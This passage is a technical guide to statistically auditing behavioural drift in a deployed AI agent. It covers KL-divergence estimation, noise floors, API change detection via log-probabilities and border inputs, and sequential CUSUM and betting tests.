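Matching the rounding meant keeping some intermediate results in FP32 during scoring, as vLLM did. Keeping only one of the three groups of results in FP32 increased the divergence for both Qwen3 models, even though this added precision, because the two programs agree best when they round in the same places. When Ke and colleagues used the same implementation for generating and scoring, with a fixed order of additions, the divergence during training was zero. Thinking Machines Lab found a divergence of about 0.001, with occasional spikes, between the generating and training software in one training run, and zero when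 the two computed identical results.

The number of processors and the number format also affect the noise. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) ran vLLM across four graphics processors and found a persistent divergence from the training software. Making the order of operations independent of batch size reduced the divergence, but it disappeared only when the order was also independent of the number of processors. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, which is more precise but covers a narrower range. The mismatch in the log ratio of whole replies grew with their length in BF16 and was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

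To measure the noise floor, an auditor has to run the reference repeatedly while varying whatever varies in service. Running it twice on an idle machine isn't enough, because the same program with the same inputs and batch size usually gives identical results, so the measured noise would be zero. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found identical results across repeated BF16 runs of a small model, but switching to FP16 changed many of its outputs.

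The auditor can measure the noise in the estimate by treating the archived reference as if it were the current policy. They generate replies to the frozen situations on the normal serving system under ordinary load and save the log-probabilities. They then score the same replies with the same reference at another time of day, on each type of hardware in use, with a different number of processors, and with any other software the audit relies on. Each comparison should use the same estimator and as many situations as the real audit. Changing one condition at a time shows where the noise comes from, and changing them together gives the figure to report. The auditor needs to repeat the test several times, since the spikes in the Thinking Machines run suggest that an average from a quiet day could be too low.

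By the rough guide above, measuring a noise floor of 0.0005 nats per token with a 10% standard error takes about 400,000 tokens if the plain log ratio is used. The exact sum should need far fewer. More samples make the estimate more precise but do not lower the noise floor, because the two sets of probabilities really are different.

Much of the noise disappears if the auditor scores both policies with the same software, hardware and batch size, since the same weights and prompt then give the same log-probabilities. But this can hide part of the drift. Let μ be the current policy as the serving system actually runs it, and π the same policy in the scoring software. Averaging the log ratio over replies from μ gives

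$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\Big[\ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\Big] = \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_0) - \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$$

The estimate is too low by the size of the mismatch between the serving and scoring software. A mismatch of 0.0005 nats per token hardly matters for an agent that has drifted by 0.01 nats per token. But if a provider moves the agent to lower numerical precision without changing the weights, scoring both policies in the old software gives an estimated drift of exactly zero. An auditor who wants to detect changes in serving also needs the log-probabilities that the serving system records as it generates each reply.

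The auditor should report the noise floor next to the drift figure, in the same unit, and should not subtract one from the other. For the office agent, a drift of 5 nats per reply is well above a noise floor of 0.2 to 0.4. A new release with a measured drift of 0.3 nats per reply from the old one could be the same policy running on different software.

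## Estimating the divergence when probabilities are hidden or partial

An outside auditor usually can't run either policy on their own machines. They can give the office agent a situation and see what it does, and some services also return the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens. The auditor then has to estimate the divergence from how often each action occurs. This estimate is too high on average and can be infinite by chance. No sample of realistic size can prove a very large drift.

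### Counting coded actions

The auditor sorts each of n decisions into one of K categories and divides each count by n to get an observed frequency p̂. The plug-in estimate puts these frequencies into the KL formula in place of the current policy's unknown probabilities:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \hat p_i \ln \frac{\hat p_i}{q_i}$$

q is the reference policy's probability for each category in the same situation. Suppose for now that the auditor knows q, perhaps from many thousands of runs made before the provider withdrew the old model. The table shows an audit of 100 decisions.

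| Action | Reference probability | Observed count | Contribution in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks permission | 60% | 52 | −0.074 |
| Sends without asking | 20% | 27 | 0.081 |
| Saves a draft | 12% | 12 | 0 |
| Asks a clarifying question | 5% | 6 | 0.011 |
| Declines | 3% | 3 | 0 |

The estimated divergence totals 0.018 nats, which is slightly less than an unchanged agent would produce on average, even though the agent seems to send without asking much more often than it used to.

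### The upward bias and the no-change cutoff

Chance makes the observed frequencies differ from the true probabilities, and KL divergence is positive whichever way they differ. Near equality it is about half the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the reference probability. For an unchanged policy, the squared difference in category i averages q(1 − q)/n. Dividing by q and adding up over all categories gives (K − 1)/n, and half of this is the bias:

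$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{K-1}{2n}$$

The same approximation gives a cutoff. *Chernoff-type Concentration of Empirical Probabilities in Relative Entropy* (2020) states that, for an unchanged policy, n times the estimate approaches half of a chi-squared variable (the sum of K − 1 squared standard normal variables, where K − 1 is the degrees of freedom). With five actions, the chi-squared variable stays below 9.49 in 95% of cases, so the cutoff is 9.49/(2n).

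| Decisions | Bias with five actions | 95% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.047 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.0095 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.0024 |

The divergence of 0.018 nats in the example is well below the cutoff for 100 decisions. If the auditor had seen the same percentages in 2,000 decisions, the divergence would be seven times the cutoff for that sample size, and the auditor could be confident that the policy had changed.

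When the reference probabilities are known, the expected estimate is exactly the true divergence plus the expected divergence between the observed frequencies and the current policy. The second term is the bias, and it is the same whether or not the policy has drifted. The auditor can therefore subtract (K − 1)/(2n) from the estimate to report the size of the drift, and compare the uncorrected estimate with the cutoff. In the example, the corrected value is −0.002, which the auditor should leave negative for the same reason as with the log ratio.

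The chi-squared cutoff is only an approximation. *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy* (2019) proves a bound that holds for every sample size, but for 100 decisions and five actions it gives a cutoff of 0.11 nats, more than twice the chi-squared cutoff. Simulation is more practical. The auditor draws 100 decisions from the reference probabilities ten thousand times, computes the estimate each time, and sets the cutoff at the value that 5% of the results exceed.

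Averaging over situations doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the auditor has ten replies in each of 200 situations and estimates the divergence separately in each. Each estimate is biased upward by about 0.2 nats, and so is their average, despite the 2,000 decisions in total. Pooling all the decisions lowers the bias to 0.001 nats but discards which actions were taken in which situations. A reasonable compromise is to use fewer situations with more replies in each, or to group situations that the reference policy treated alike.

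### Choosing the categories

Fewer categories mean less bias and a lower cutoff. With two categories, "asks" and "goes ahead", the cutoff for 100 decisions is 0.019 nats, and the audit would detect the permission example's fall from 90% to 80% about four times in five. But if the agent began declining tasks it used to ask about, a two-category audit would miss the change if the auditor had counted both responses as "does not send".

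The categories should follow the decisions the owner cares about, with an "other" category for anything unexpected. The auditor can merge rare actions unless they are dangerous, in which case their counts should be reported separately. The auditor has to choose the categories before seeing the current policy's decisions, because someone who tries twenty schemes and keeps the one with the largest divergence will often find drift in an unchanged agent.

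Sorting actions into categories never raises the measured divergence above the true one, because it leaves out the differences within each category, which never contribute a negative amount. For example, suppose the agent asks permission 70% of the time, compared with 80% for the baseline, and saves a draft 20% of the time, compared with 10%. The divergence is 0.045 nats, but merging the two actions into one category reduces it to zero.

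Random labelling errors also lower the divergence. If a labeller gets 5% of the decisions in the permission example wrong, the true divergence between the labels falls from 0.044 nats to 0.029. The true divergence between labels cannot exceed the divergence between whole replies, but an estimate of it from a small sample can.

### Empty categories and smoothing

A count of zero in the denominator makes the plug-in estimate infinite. The forward KL has the observed frequencies in the denominator, so this happens whenever the sample misses an action that the reference policy takes. An action with a probability of 1% is missing from 37% of samples of 100, so the estimate would often be infinite even for an unchanged agent. The reverse KL has the same problem when the auditor estimates the reference probabilities from a sample.

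The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number γ to every count. Van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025), in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, give the formula:

$$q_i = \frac{m_i + \gamma}{m + K\gamma}$$

where m is the number of reference decisions and m_i is the count in category i. Adding 1 gives the Laplace estimator, and adding ½ gives the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator.

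Smoothing makes the result finite, but the value may depend mostly on γ. Suppose the five actions occur 60, 20, 12, 8 and 0 times in 100 reference decisions, and 60, 20, 12, 7 and 1 times in 100 current decisions, so that the samples differ in a single decision.

| Added to each reference count | Estimated reverse KL in nats |
|---|---|
| 0 | infinite |
| 0.000001 | 0.129 |
| 0.01 | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 0.0032 |
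| 1 | 0.0019 |

The 95% cutoff for two samples of this size, explained below, is 0.095 nats. An auditor who adds a millionth to avoid dividing by zero would report a change, and one who adds a half would not. We can't tell from the data which value is right, because a reference policy that declined in none of 100 decisions might decline 3% of the time or never.

Adding a half or one to each count is a sensible default when there are few categories. But with 1,000 categories and 100 reference decisions, adding one creates ten invented observations for every real one and makes the reference look almost uniform. The auditor should choose γ in advance, report it, and list any action that appears in only one sample. Collecting more reference decisions is better where possible. With the Laplace estimator, the expected divergence of a known policy from its smoothed frequencies is at most (K − 1)/m,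 or 0.002 nats for five actions and 2,000 decisions.

Van der Hoeven and colleagues also show that small probabilities make KL harder to estimate reliably than total variation. In their proof, the difference disappears once every action has a large enough expected count, about 147 for five actions and 95% confidence. This condition is cautious, and a common rule of thumb for the chi-squared cutoff requires an expected count of only five.

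### When the reference is also a sample

If both sets of frequencies come from samples, both contribute noise. For an unchanged policy, the bias and cutoff become

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{K-1}{2}\Big(\frac1n + \frac1m\Big), \qquad \text{cutoff} \approx \frac{c}{2}\Big(\frac1n + \frac1m\Big)$$

where c is the same chi-squared value, 9.49 for five actions. With 100 decisions from each policy, the bias is 0.04 and the cutoff is 0.095, twice the values for a known reference. With 2,000 reference decisions and 100 current ones, they are 0.021 and 0.050, so the reference is almost as good as known.

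Once the policy has drifted, the current and reference samples each contribute to the standard error too, as *Divergence measures estimation and its asymptotic normality theory in the discrete case* (2018) sets out. In the permission example with 2,000 current decisions, the standard error is 0.007 nats if the reference probabilities are known and 0.010 nats if they are estimated from another 2,000 decisions.

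Actions that the reference policy rarely took remain a serious problem that no estimator fully solves. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) prove in *Estimation of KL Divergence* that the worst-case error is unbounded for any sample sizes. Suppose the current agent deletes a file half the time. The reverse KL is 6.2 nats if the reference policy did so one time in a million, and 9.7 nats if one time in a billion. A sample of 2,000 reference decisions will almost certainly look the same in both cases.

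An accurate estimate therefore requires assuming a limit on how much more likely any action has become. If no action has become more than f times as likely, Bu and colleagues show that the smoothed plug-in estimate needs many more than K current decisions and many more than K × f reference decisions. With K = 20 categories and f = 50, that is well over 1,000 reference decisions. A more sophisticated estimator reduces both requirements by a factor of about ln K, and *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) independently reached the same improvement. For a short list of actions the gain is small, and the auditor would do better to collect more reference decisions while the old model is still available.

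### Training a classifier to tell the policies apart

A classifier can look for differences that nobody thought to label. The auditor gives both policies the same situations, collects equal numbers of replies, and trains a classifier on some of them to estimate the probability c(y) that reply y came from the current policy. For an ideal classifier,

$$\ln \frac{c(y)}{1-c(y)} = \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

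Averaging the left-hand side over new replies from the current policy then estimates the reverse KL without access to either policy's probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues used this kind of network to compare the states that two policies visit.

A real classifier can be overconfident and give an estimate that is too high. The Donsker–Varadhan bound is safer because it holds for any bounded function f of the reply:

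$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(y)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{f(y)}\big]$$

The two sides are equal when f is the true log ratio. In the permission example, this gives 0.0444 nats, while a rough guess that scores asking as 0 and going ahead as 0.5 gives 0.037. A program can train f to maximize the right-hand side, but *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) explains why this fails when the divergence is large. The second average can depend almost entirely on reference replies so rare that the sample contains none, which makes the computed bound too high.

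A simpler method is to treat the classifier's verdict as a coding scheme with two categories. Suppose that, on replies it has never seen, the classifier attributes 90% of the current policy's replies and 10% of the reference policy's to the current policy. The divergence between the two policies' verdict distributions is 1.76 nats. Coding cannot increase the divergence, so the replies must diverge by at least this much, apart from sampling error. The test replies have to be new because a classifier can memorise its training data and perfectly separate those replies even if the two policies are identical.

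Such a classifier will use whatever differs most, which may be the use of bullet points rather than the decision to send an email. Running it on a list of the agent's tool calls, with free text removed, gives a more relevant measure of behavioural drift.

### What samples cannot certify

Without assumptions about the policies, no method can certify a divergence much larger than ln N nats from N samples. McAllester and Stratos prove this for any lower bound on KL(p‖q) computed from N samples of q, even when p is fully known. If the bound is valid with probability 1 − δ for every pair of distributions, it is below ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

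For reverse KL, q is the reference policy. A second reference policy could behave like the first but, once in N replies on average, reply as the current policy would. Its probability for any reply would be at least 1/N times the current policy's, so the reverse KL from it would be at most ln N. But N replies from the second policy have at least a one in four chance of containing none of these exceptions, in which case they look just like replies from the first. A valid method has to allow for the second policy, so it can't reliably report more than ln N for the first.

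The limit is 6.9 nats for 1,000 reference replies and 13.8 for a million. This limit doesn't matter for a drift of 0.0444 nats per decision, but to measure the office agent's 30 nats per episode, an auditor would need at least ten trillion reference episodes. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the limit for when both distributions are known only from samples.

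McAllester and Stratos's result limits what an auditor can guarantee, but an estimate without a guarantee may still be close. They suggest training models to predict the data and calculating the estimate from the models' cross-entropy (their average negative log probability), which in their experiments gave realistic estimates of large mutual information. An auditor could similarly train one small language model on each policy's replies and average the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, though the result might be too high or too low. Samples alone can't give a finite upper limit either, because an action that neither sample contains could make the true divergence infinite.

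### Using the top few log-probabilities

Some services return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position. An auditor can use these to calculate a lower bound on the next-token divergence, with no sampling error, by treating each token listed for both policies as its own category and grouping all other tokens into one category. Suppose the reference policy gives three opening words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 15%, leaving 5% for the rest, and the current policy gives them 45%, 40% and 8%, leaving 7%. The lower bound is then 0.041 nats.

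The last category, "everything else", can hide a much larger difference. If the current policy puts its whole 7% on a single token that had only a thousandth of the reference policy's 5%, the divergence is another 0.48 nats higher. The auditor has to put any token that appears in only one list into "everything else", because all they know about its probability under the other policy is that it is no higher than the lowest one in that policy's list.

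The two policies' probabilities must also be compared given the same preceding text. If the service returns log-probabilities only for text it has just generated, the auditor can compare the first token of a reply but usually not the later ones, because the two replies usually differ by then. If the log-probabilities describe the model at a temperature of 1, as they commonly do, the result doesn't measure the drift of an agent that runs at 0.7.

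### Log-probability tracking

One output token can be enough to detect that a provider has changed a rented model or the software that runs it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) propose repeatedly sending the letter "x" and recording the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. They could reach 710 endpoints, each one model as served by one provider, through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Of these endpoints, 23% returned log-probabilities.

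The log-probabilities vary from request to request, so the method compares averages over two sets of N responses. For each token i that appears in any response, let a be its average log-probability in one set and b its average in the other. The test statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} |a_i - b_i|$$

where T is the number of different tokens. If a response does not list a token, the method uses the lowest log-probability in that response. It then shuffles all 2N responses into two random sets many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the observed one.

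Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on TinyChange, their collection of 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. They fine-tuned some, deleted weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. Each score in the table is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices.

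| Method | What it compares | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | First-token log-probabilities for "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MET | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the first two scores overlap, so tracking's clearer advantage is its lower cost. Tracking was also much more sensitive to small changes. It detected a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. It also detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions detected deletion only at about 6% and MET only at half. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights far less.

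The team then queried 189 live endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged a change only when S, computed between neighbouring 24-hour windows, was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This gave 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. They found none in 6.9 endpoint-years at OpenAI. No provider confirmed a change. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details. The shifts in output are therefore unexplained, and may come from changes in hardware or software as well as new weights.

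S is also not a KL divergence, because it gives every listed token the same weight. Suppose one token has a probability of 99.9%, and nineteen others share the remaining 0.1%. If the nineteen all double in probability, S is 0.66, but the reverse KL is only 0.0004 nats.

A provider could evade the test by recognising the prompt and returning stored values. A routine API change can also make the test fail. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which made one-token requests impossible there.

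### Border inputs

Most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the output text. It uses "border inputs", prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token.

At a temperature near zero, a tie is extremely sensitive to small changes. If the raw scores of two leading tokens differ by Δ, the model picks the higher one with probability

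$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\text{temperature}}}$$

When the two scores are equal, the model picks each token half the time. If an update then raises one score by 0.01, that token's probability becomes 50.25% at a temperature of 1 but 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. Without a tie, the leading token stays ahead and the output doesn't change. The paper proves more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small weight change grows without limit if there is a tie, for almost any such change, and falls to zero if there isn't, where the noise comes from sampling.

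B3IT finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Exact ties should be almost impossible, but rounding and the nondeterminism described earlier make near-ties behave like exact ones. The method then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference. Each later test sends five prompts three times each.

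In theory, the test reports a change whenever a token appears in one set of answers but not the other. With three new answers per prompt, this rule would often raise false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will be identical a quarter of the time, and this would happen for at least one of five prompts in 76% of tests. The experiments instead used the total variation distance between the old and new answers, averaged over the prompts.

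On altered versions of nine open models, B3IT scored 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. MET, at a temperature of zero, scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT scored 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 inexpensive live endpoints. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts, and on 78% with 2,000 prompts and some extra methods for reasoning models. The search failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible. Most border inputs were specific to one model, so an auditor has to search again for each model.

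In a separate trial, the team monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes: the provider had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters. At the average price of these endpoints, monitoring one hourly would cost $0.52 a year.

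B3IT is so sensitive because it exaggerates small changes, which means its result doesn't show how large they are. In the example of the tied tokens, the reverse KL at a temperature of 1 is only about 0.00001 nats, although the answers at a temperature near zero change completely. An update that altered every decision the agent makes could trigger the same alarm. The test prompts also leave out the office agent's own instructions and tools, so B3IT would not detect a change to those.

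Both methods work best as triggers for a proper audit. When an alarm persists, the auditor can rerun the frozen situations and compute the plug-in estimate for the decisions that matter. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) offers an alternative that uses natural-language prompts and a statistic designed for repeated testing as data arrive. An auditor who relies on alarms alone will miss any drift caused by a lengthening context.

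## Tracking the divergence over time

A single audit measures drift on one date, so an owner who wants to learn of a change soon after it happens has to repeat the measurement and plot the results over time. Each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm, but waiting for more data before raising an alarm delays the detection of a real change.

### Choosing a window

Each point in the series is the divergence from the same frozen reference over a window, such as the last 500 decisions. A shorter window shows changes sooner but is noisier. With five actions, the no-change cutoff is five times as high for 100 decisions as for 500.

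A long window is slow to show a change because it mixes old behaviour with new. If the office agent's rate of asking permission falls from 90% to 80% halfway through a window, the rate across the window is 85%. The plug-in estimate is then about 0.012 nats, little more than a quarter of the 0.0444 it will eventually reach. An auditor who has both policies' probabilities can instead average the exact divergence of each decision, which gives half the final value for the same window.

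The best window length depends on the size of the change. *Data-Adaptive Symmetric CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) calculates the window with the shortest detection delay from the tolerated interval between false alarms and the divergence between old and new behaviour. An auditor doesn't know that divergence in advance, so it makes sense to keep two series, with a window of about a day for large changes and a month for small ones.

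Each point on the plot needs a confidence interval, and the plot should show the noise floor. Overlapping windows share data, so five high points in a row may all come from one unusual afternoon. A high point is also usually followed by a lower one by chance alone, which is the likely source of the "restoring force" in *Drift No More?*. Comparing neighbouring 24-hour windows, as Chauvin and colleagues did, works for sudden changes but can miss slow drift, as can any comparison with a moving reference.

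### Fixed prompts beside live traffic

When divergence is measured on live traffic, a change in the customers can look like a change in the agent. The auditor should also run the frozen situations through the agent at a steady rate, for example 50 a day. If divergence rises in both series, the policy has probably changed. If it rises only in the live series, either the inputs have changed or the agent has drifted in situations that the frozen set does not cover.

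The labeller can change too, especially if it is a language model behind an API. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies this problem for an AI product whose replies are graded by a stronger model. A falling average grade could mean a worse product or a stricter grader. To tell which, Li uses 200 old items already graded by people, called "anchors", and has the grader regrade one for every five positions in the stream. The product cannot affect the old items, so a shift in their grades has to come from the grader. The method attributes the drift to the grader if the anchor grades trigger an alarm before the product grades do, or within 300 items afterwards.

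Li tested this by giving the grading model a stricter prompt. The method attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on assistant replies and in all 120 runs on summaries. In half of these runs the product had also become worse, but the verdict does not show this, so the auditor has to restore the old grader and measure again. The method also needs enough anchors. When Li simulated a shift in the grades, using only 50 anchors and regrading one every 20 items, the method attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the grader had changed.

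For the office agent, the equivalent is a few hundred old replies that people have labelled "asks" or "goes ahead". Every week, the auditor has the labelling model relabel them and compares the results.

### Separate series for each type of situation

A change confined to one type of situation can be hard to detect in a pooled series. Suppose 5% of the agent's decisions concern contracts, and in these it now asks permission 60% of the time instead of 90%. The reverse KL for contracts is 0.311 nats. If the agent still asks 90% of the time elsewhere, its overall rate falls only to 88.5%, which gives a divergence of 0.0012 nats. By the delay formula below, a pooled chart would need about 7,700 decisions to detect this change. A separate chart for contracts would need about 30 contract decisions, or about 600 decisions overall.

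Using 20 such charts need not mean more false alarms. If each receives a twentieth of the traffic and gives one false alarm per 10,000 of its own decisions, the overall rate is also one per 10,000 decisions. Li found that separate series had a similar advantage in practice. They detected a mild decline in one topic that a pooled series missed at all three sampling rates. The auditor should choose the types before monitoring begins and make them broad enough that each receives more than a few decisions a month.

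### Keeping a log of known changes

To find the cause of an alarm, the auditor needs a dated log of everything that might have changed the measured divergence. Besides the causes of drift already described, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in the retrieval system, user feedback and refusal rules. The log should also include changes to the audit itself, such as a new labeller.

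The log should record what the system actually ran, because people sometimes make unauthorised changes. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A program that saves a fingerprint of the full prompt every hour would show when such a change happened, even if nobody reported it.

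Some causes are harmless. On one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues flagged, the tokens' text changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. A change logged close to the alarm is only a candidate cause. The auditor can test it by undoing only that change and checking whether the divergence on the frozen situations falls.

### Why repeated ordinary tests raise false alarms

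An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the auditor runs it once, on a sample size fixed in advance. If the auditor runs it every week on new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%, even though the agent hasn't changed. With daily tests, the auditor should expect about 18 false alarms a year. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that any fixed-sample test repeated indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm.

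Li measured how often a rolling test raises false alarms. The test checks the gap between the grader's grades and the human grades each time a new anchor grade arrives, which Li describes as the usual practice in industry. Over 1,200 items, it raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on the other. In streams with a real change, 16 of 60 alarms on the first dataset came before the change.

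Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of planned tests keeps the overall rate within 5%. For 52 weekly tests with five actions and 500 decisions each, this raises the cutoff from 0.0095 to about 0.019 nats. But the plan ends after a year, and each test ignores the evidence from earlier weeks, so a drift whose measured divergence stays just below the cutoff never raises an alarm, however long it lasts.

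### The cumulative log-ratio chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps the earlier evidence. It needs the reference policy π0 and a specific changed policy π to look for. After each decision, the auditor updates a running score C:

$$C_n = \max\Big(0,\; C_{n-1} + \ln\frac{\pi(a_n \mid s_n)}{\pi_0(a_n \mid s_n)}\Big), \qquad C_0 = 0$$

The chart raises an alarm when C reaches a threshold b. The table follows the score through six decisions in the permission example.

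| Decision | Log ratio | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asks | −0.118 | 0 |
| Goes ahead | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Asks | −0.118 | 0.575 |
| Asks | −0.118 | 0.458 |
| Goes ahead | 0.693 | 1.151 |
| Goes ahead | 0.693 | 1.844 |

The score cannot fall below zero, so a long period of normal behaviour does not push it so low that it hides a later change. The auditor can use the last time the score was zero as an estimate of when the change began, and compare that time with the log.

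KL divergence sets the speed of the chart. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of these methods, the average log ratio is −KL(π0‖π) before the change and KL(π‖π0) after it. For the office agent, the score is pulled towards zero by 0.0367 per decision while the policy is unchanged, and rises by 0.0444 per decision once it has changed. A threshold of b = ln γ keeps the average interval between false alarms at γ decisions or longer, so

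$$\text{expected delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

For one false alarm in 10,000 decisions, ln γ is 9.21, and the delay is about 207 decisions. If the agent makes 500 decisions a week, there is one false alarm every 20 weeks and a delay of about three days. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 52 decisions to the delay, which depends much more on the size of the drift.

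| Agent now asks | Reverse KL in nats | Approximate delay in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.0122 | 750 |
| 80% | 0.0444 | 207 |
| 70% | 0.1537 | 60 |
| 60% | 0.311 | 30 |

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same formula to a language model that starts making things up partway through a text. It estimates that the distribution of its 33 measured features after the onset diverges from the one before by about 3.5 nats per token, so in theory a detector could catch the change within a token or two. A drift in how often an agent asks permission gives far less evidence per observation.

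ln γ/KL is a lower bound on the average detection delay only in the limit of very rare false alarms, although the paper presents it as a lower bound for every detector. In the permission example, a threshold of 9.21 gives about one false alarm in 350,000 decisions and an average delay of about 190 decisions. Lowering the threshold to about 5.7 gives the intended rate of about one false alarm in 10,000 decisions and reduces the delay to about 110. The formula therefore gives a cautious estimate for planning, and simulation with the reference policy gives a better threshold.

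The delay is also only an average. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the chart detects a change of 0.005 nats after 60 observations, but with their threshold of 2, the average delay from a score of zero would be over 200 observations. The simple theory also assumes that observations are independent, and decisions within one conversation are not. The survey's remedy is to condition each probability on everything that came before. A language model's log-probabilities are already conditioned this way.

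### What is lost when the new policy is unknown

The 207 decisions assume that the auditor knows exactly how the changed agent will behave. This can be realistic if the worry is that a provider will substitute a particular smaller model. Usually, though, the auditor has to guess, and a wrong guess makes the chart slower or blind. If the true policy is ρ, the score changes on average by

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi_0) - \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi)$$

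If an agent now asks 70% of the time, a chart designed for 80% gains an average of 0.125 nats per decision, compared with 0.154 for a chart designed for 70%, so detection takes about 73 decisions instead of 60. If the agent asks 87% of the time, the chart's average change per decision is negative, and only a run of chance results will raise an alarm. A chart designed to detect a drop in asking will almost never detect an agent that starts to ask 95% of the time.

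Xie and colleagues describe two ways to avoid guessing a single new policy in advance. The generalised likelihood ratio uses whichever new policy best fits the recent data, and the mixture method averages over many possible policies. CUSUM can be updated using only its last score and the newest data, but these methods usually need older data too, so programs often limit the calculation to a recent window.

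Having to learn the new policy also delays detection. A simple mixture predicts each decision from the smoothed frequencies since the suspected change, with a half added to each count. For a drift of 0.0444 nats, the approximate delay rises from 207 decisions to 265 with two actions, and to about 410 with five. With thousands of possible tokens, the delay would be too long to be practical, which is another reason to monitor a few coded decisions.

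A moving average that gives recent log ratios more weight is simpler to run, but computing the log ratios still requires a guess at the new policy. As a simple option, an auditor could run two CUSUMs, one to detect the policy asking less often and one to detect it asking more often. Each threshold should be ln 2 higher than it would be for a single CUSUM, to keep the overall rate of false alarms the same.

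### Tests that stay valid at any stopping time

CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but a chart that runs long enough will raise one. A regulator who plans to accuse a company of changing its model may want the stronger guarantee that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. An anytime-valid test gives this guarantee no matter how often the auditor checks the results or when they stop.

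Such tests are easiest to understand as bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The auditor starts with wealth of 1. Before each decision they choose a prediction p, which gives a probability to every action, and afterwards they multiply their wealth by the probability p gave to the observed action divided by the reference's:

$$M_n = M_{n-1} \times \frac{p_n(a_n)}{\pi_0(a_n)}, \qquad M_0 = 1$$

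If the auditor predicts that the agent asks 80% of the time, instead of the baseline 90%, their wealth is multiplied by 8/9 when the agent asks and by 2 when it goes ahead. For an unchanged agent, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 8/9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1. The average is 1 for any other prediction too, so no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), if the auditor starts with a wealth of 1, the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

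If the policy has changed, the logarithm of wealth grows fastest when the auditor bets with the agent's true new probabilities. It then grows by the reverse KL per decision, on average. In the permission example, wealth therefore reaches 20 after about 68 decisions, as calculated earlier, or about 115 if the auditor has to learn the new probabilities from smoothed frequencies.

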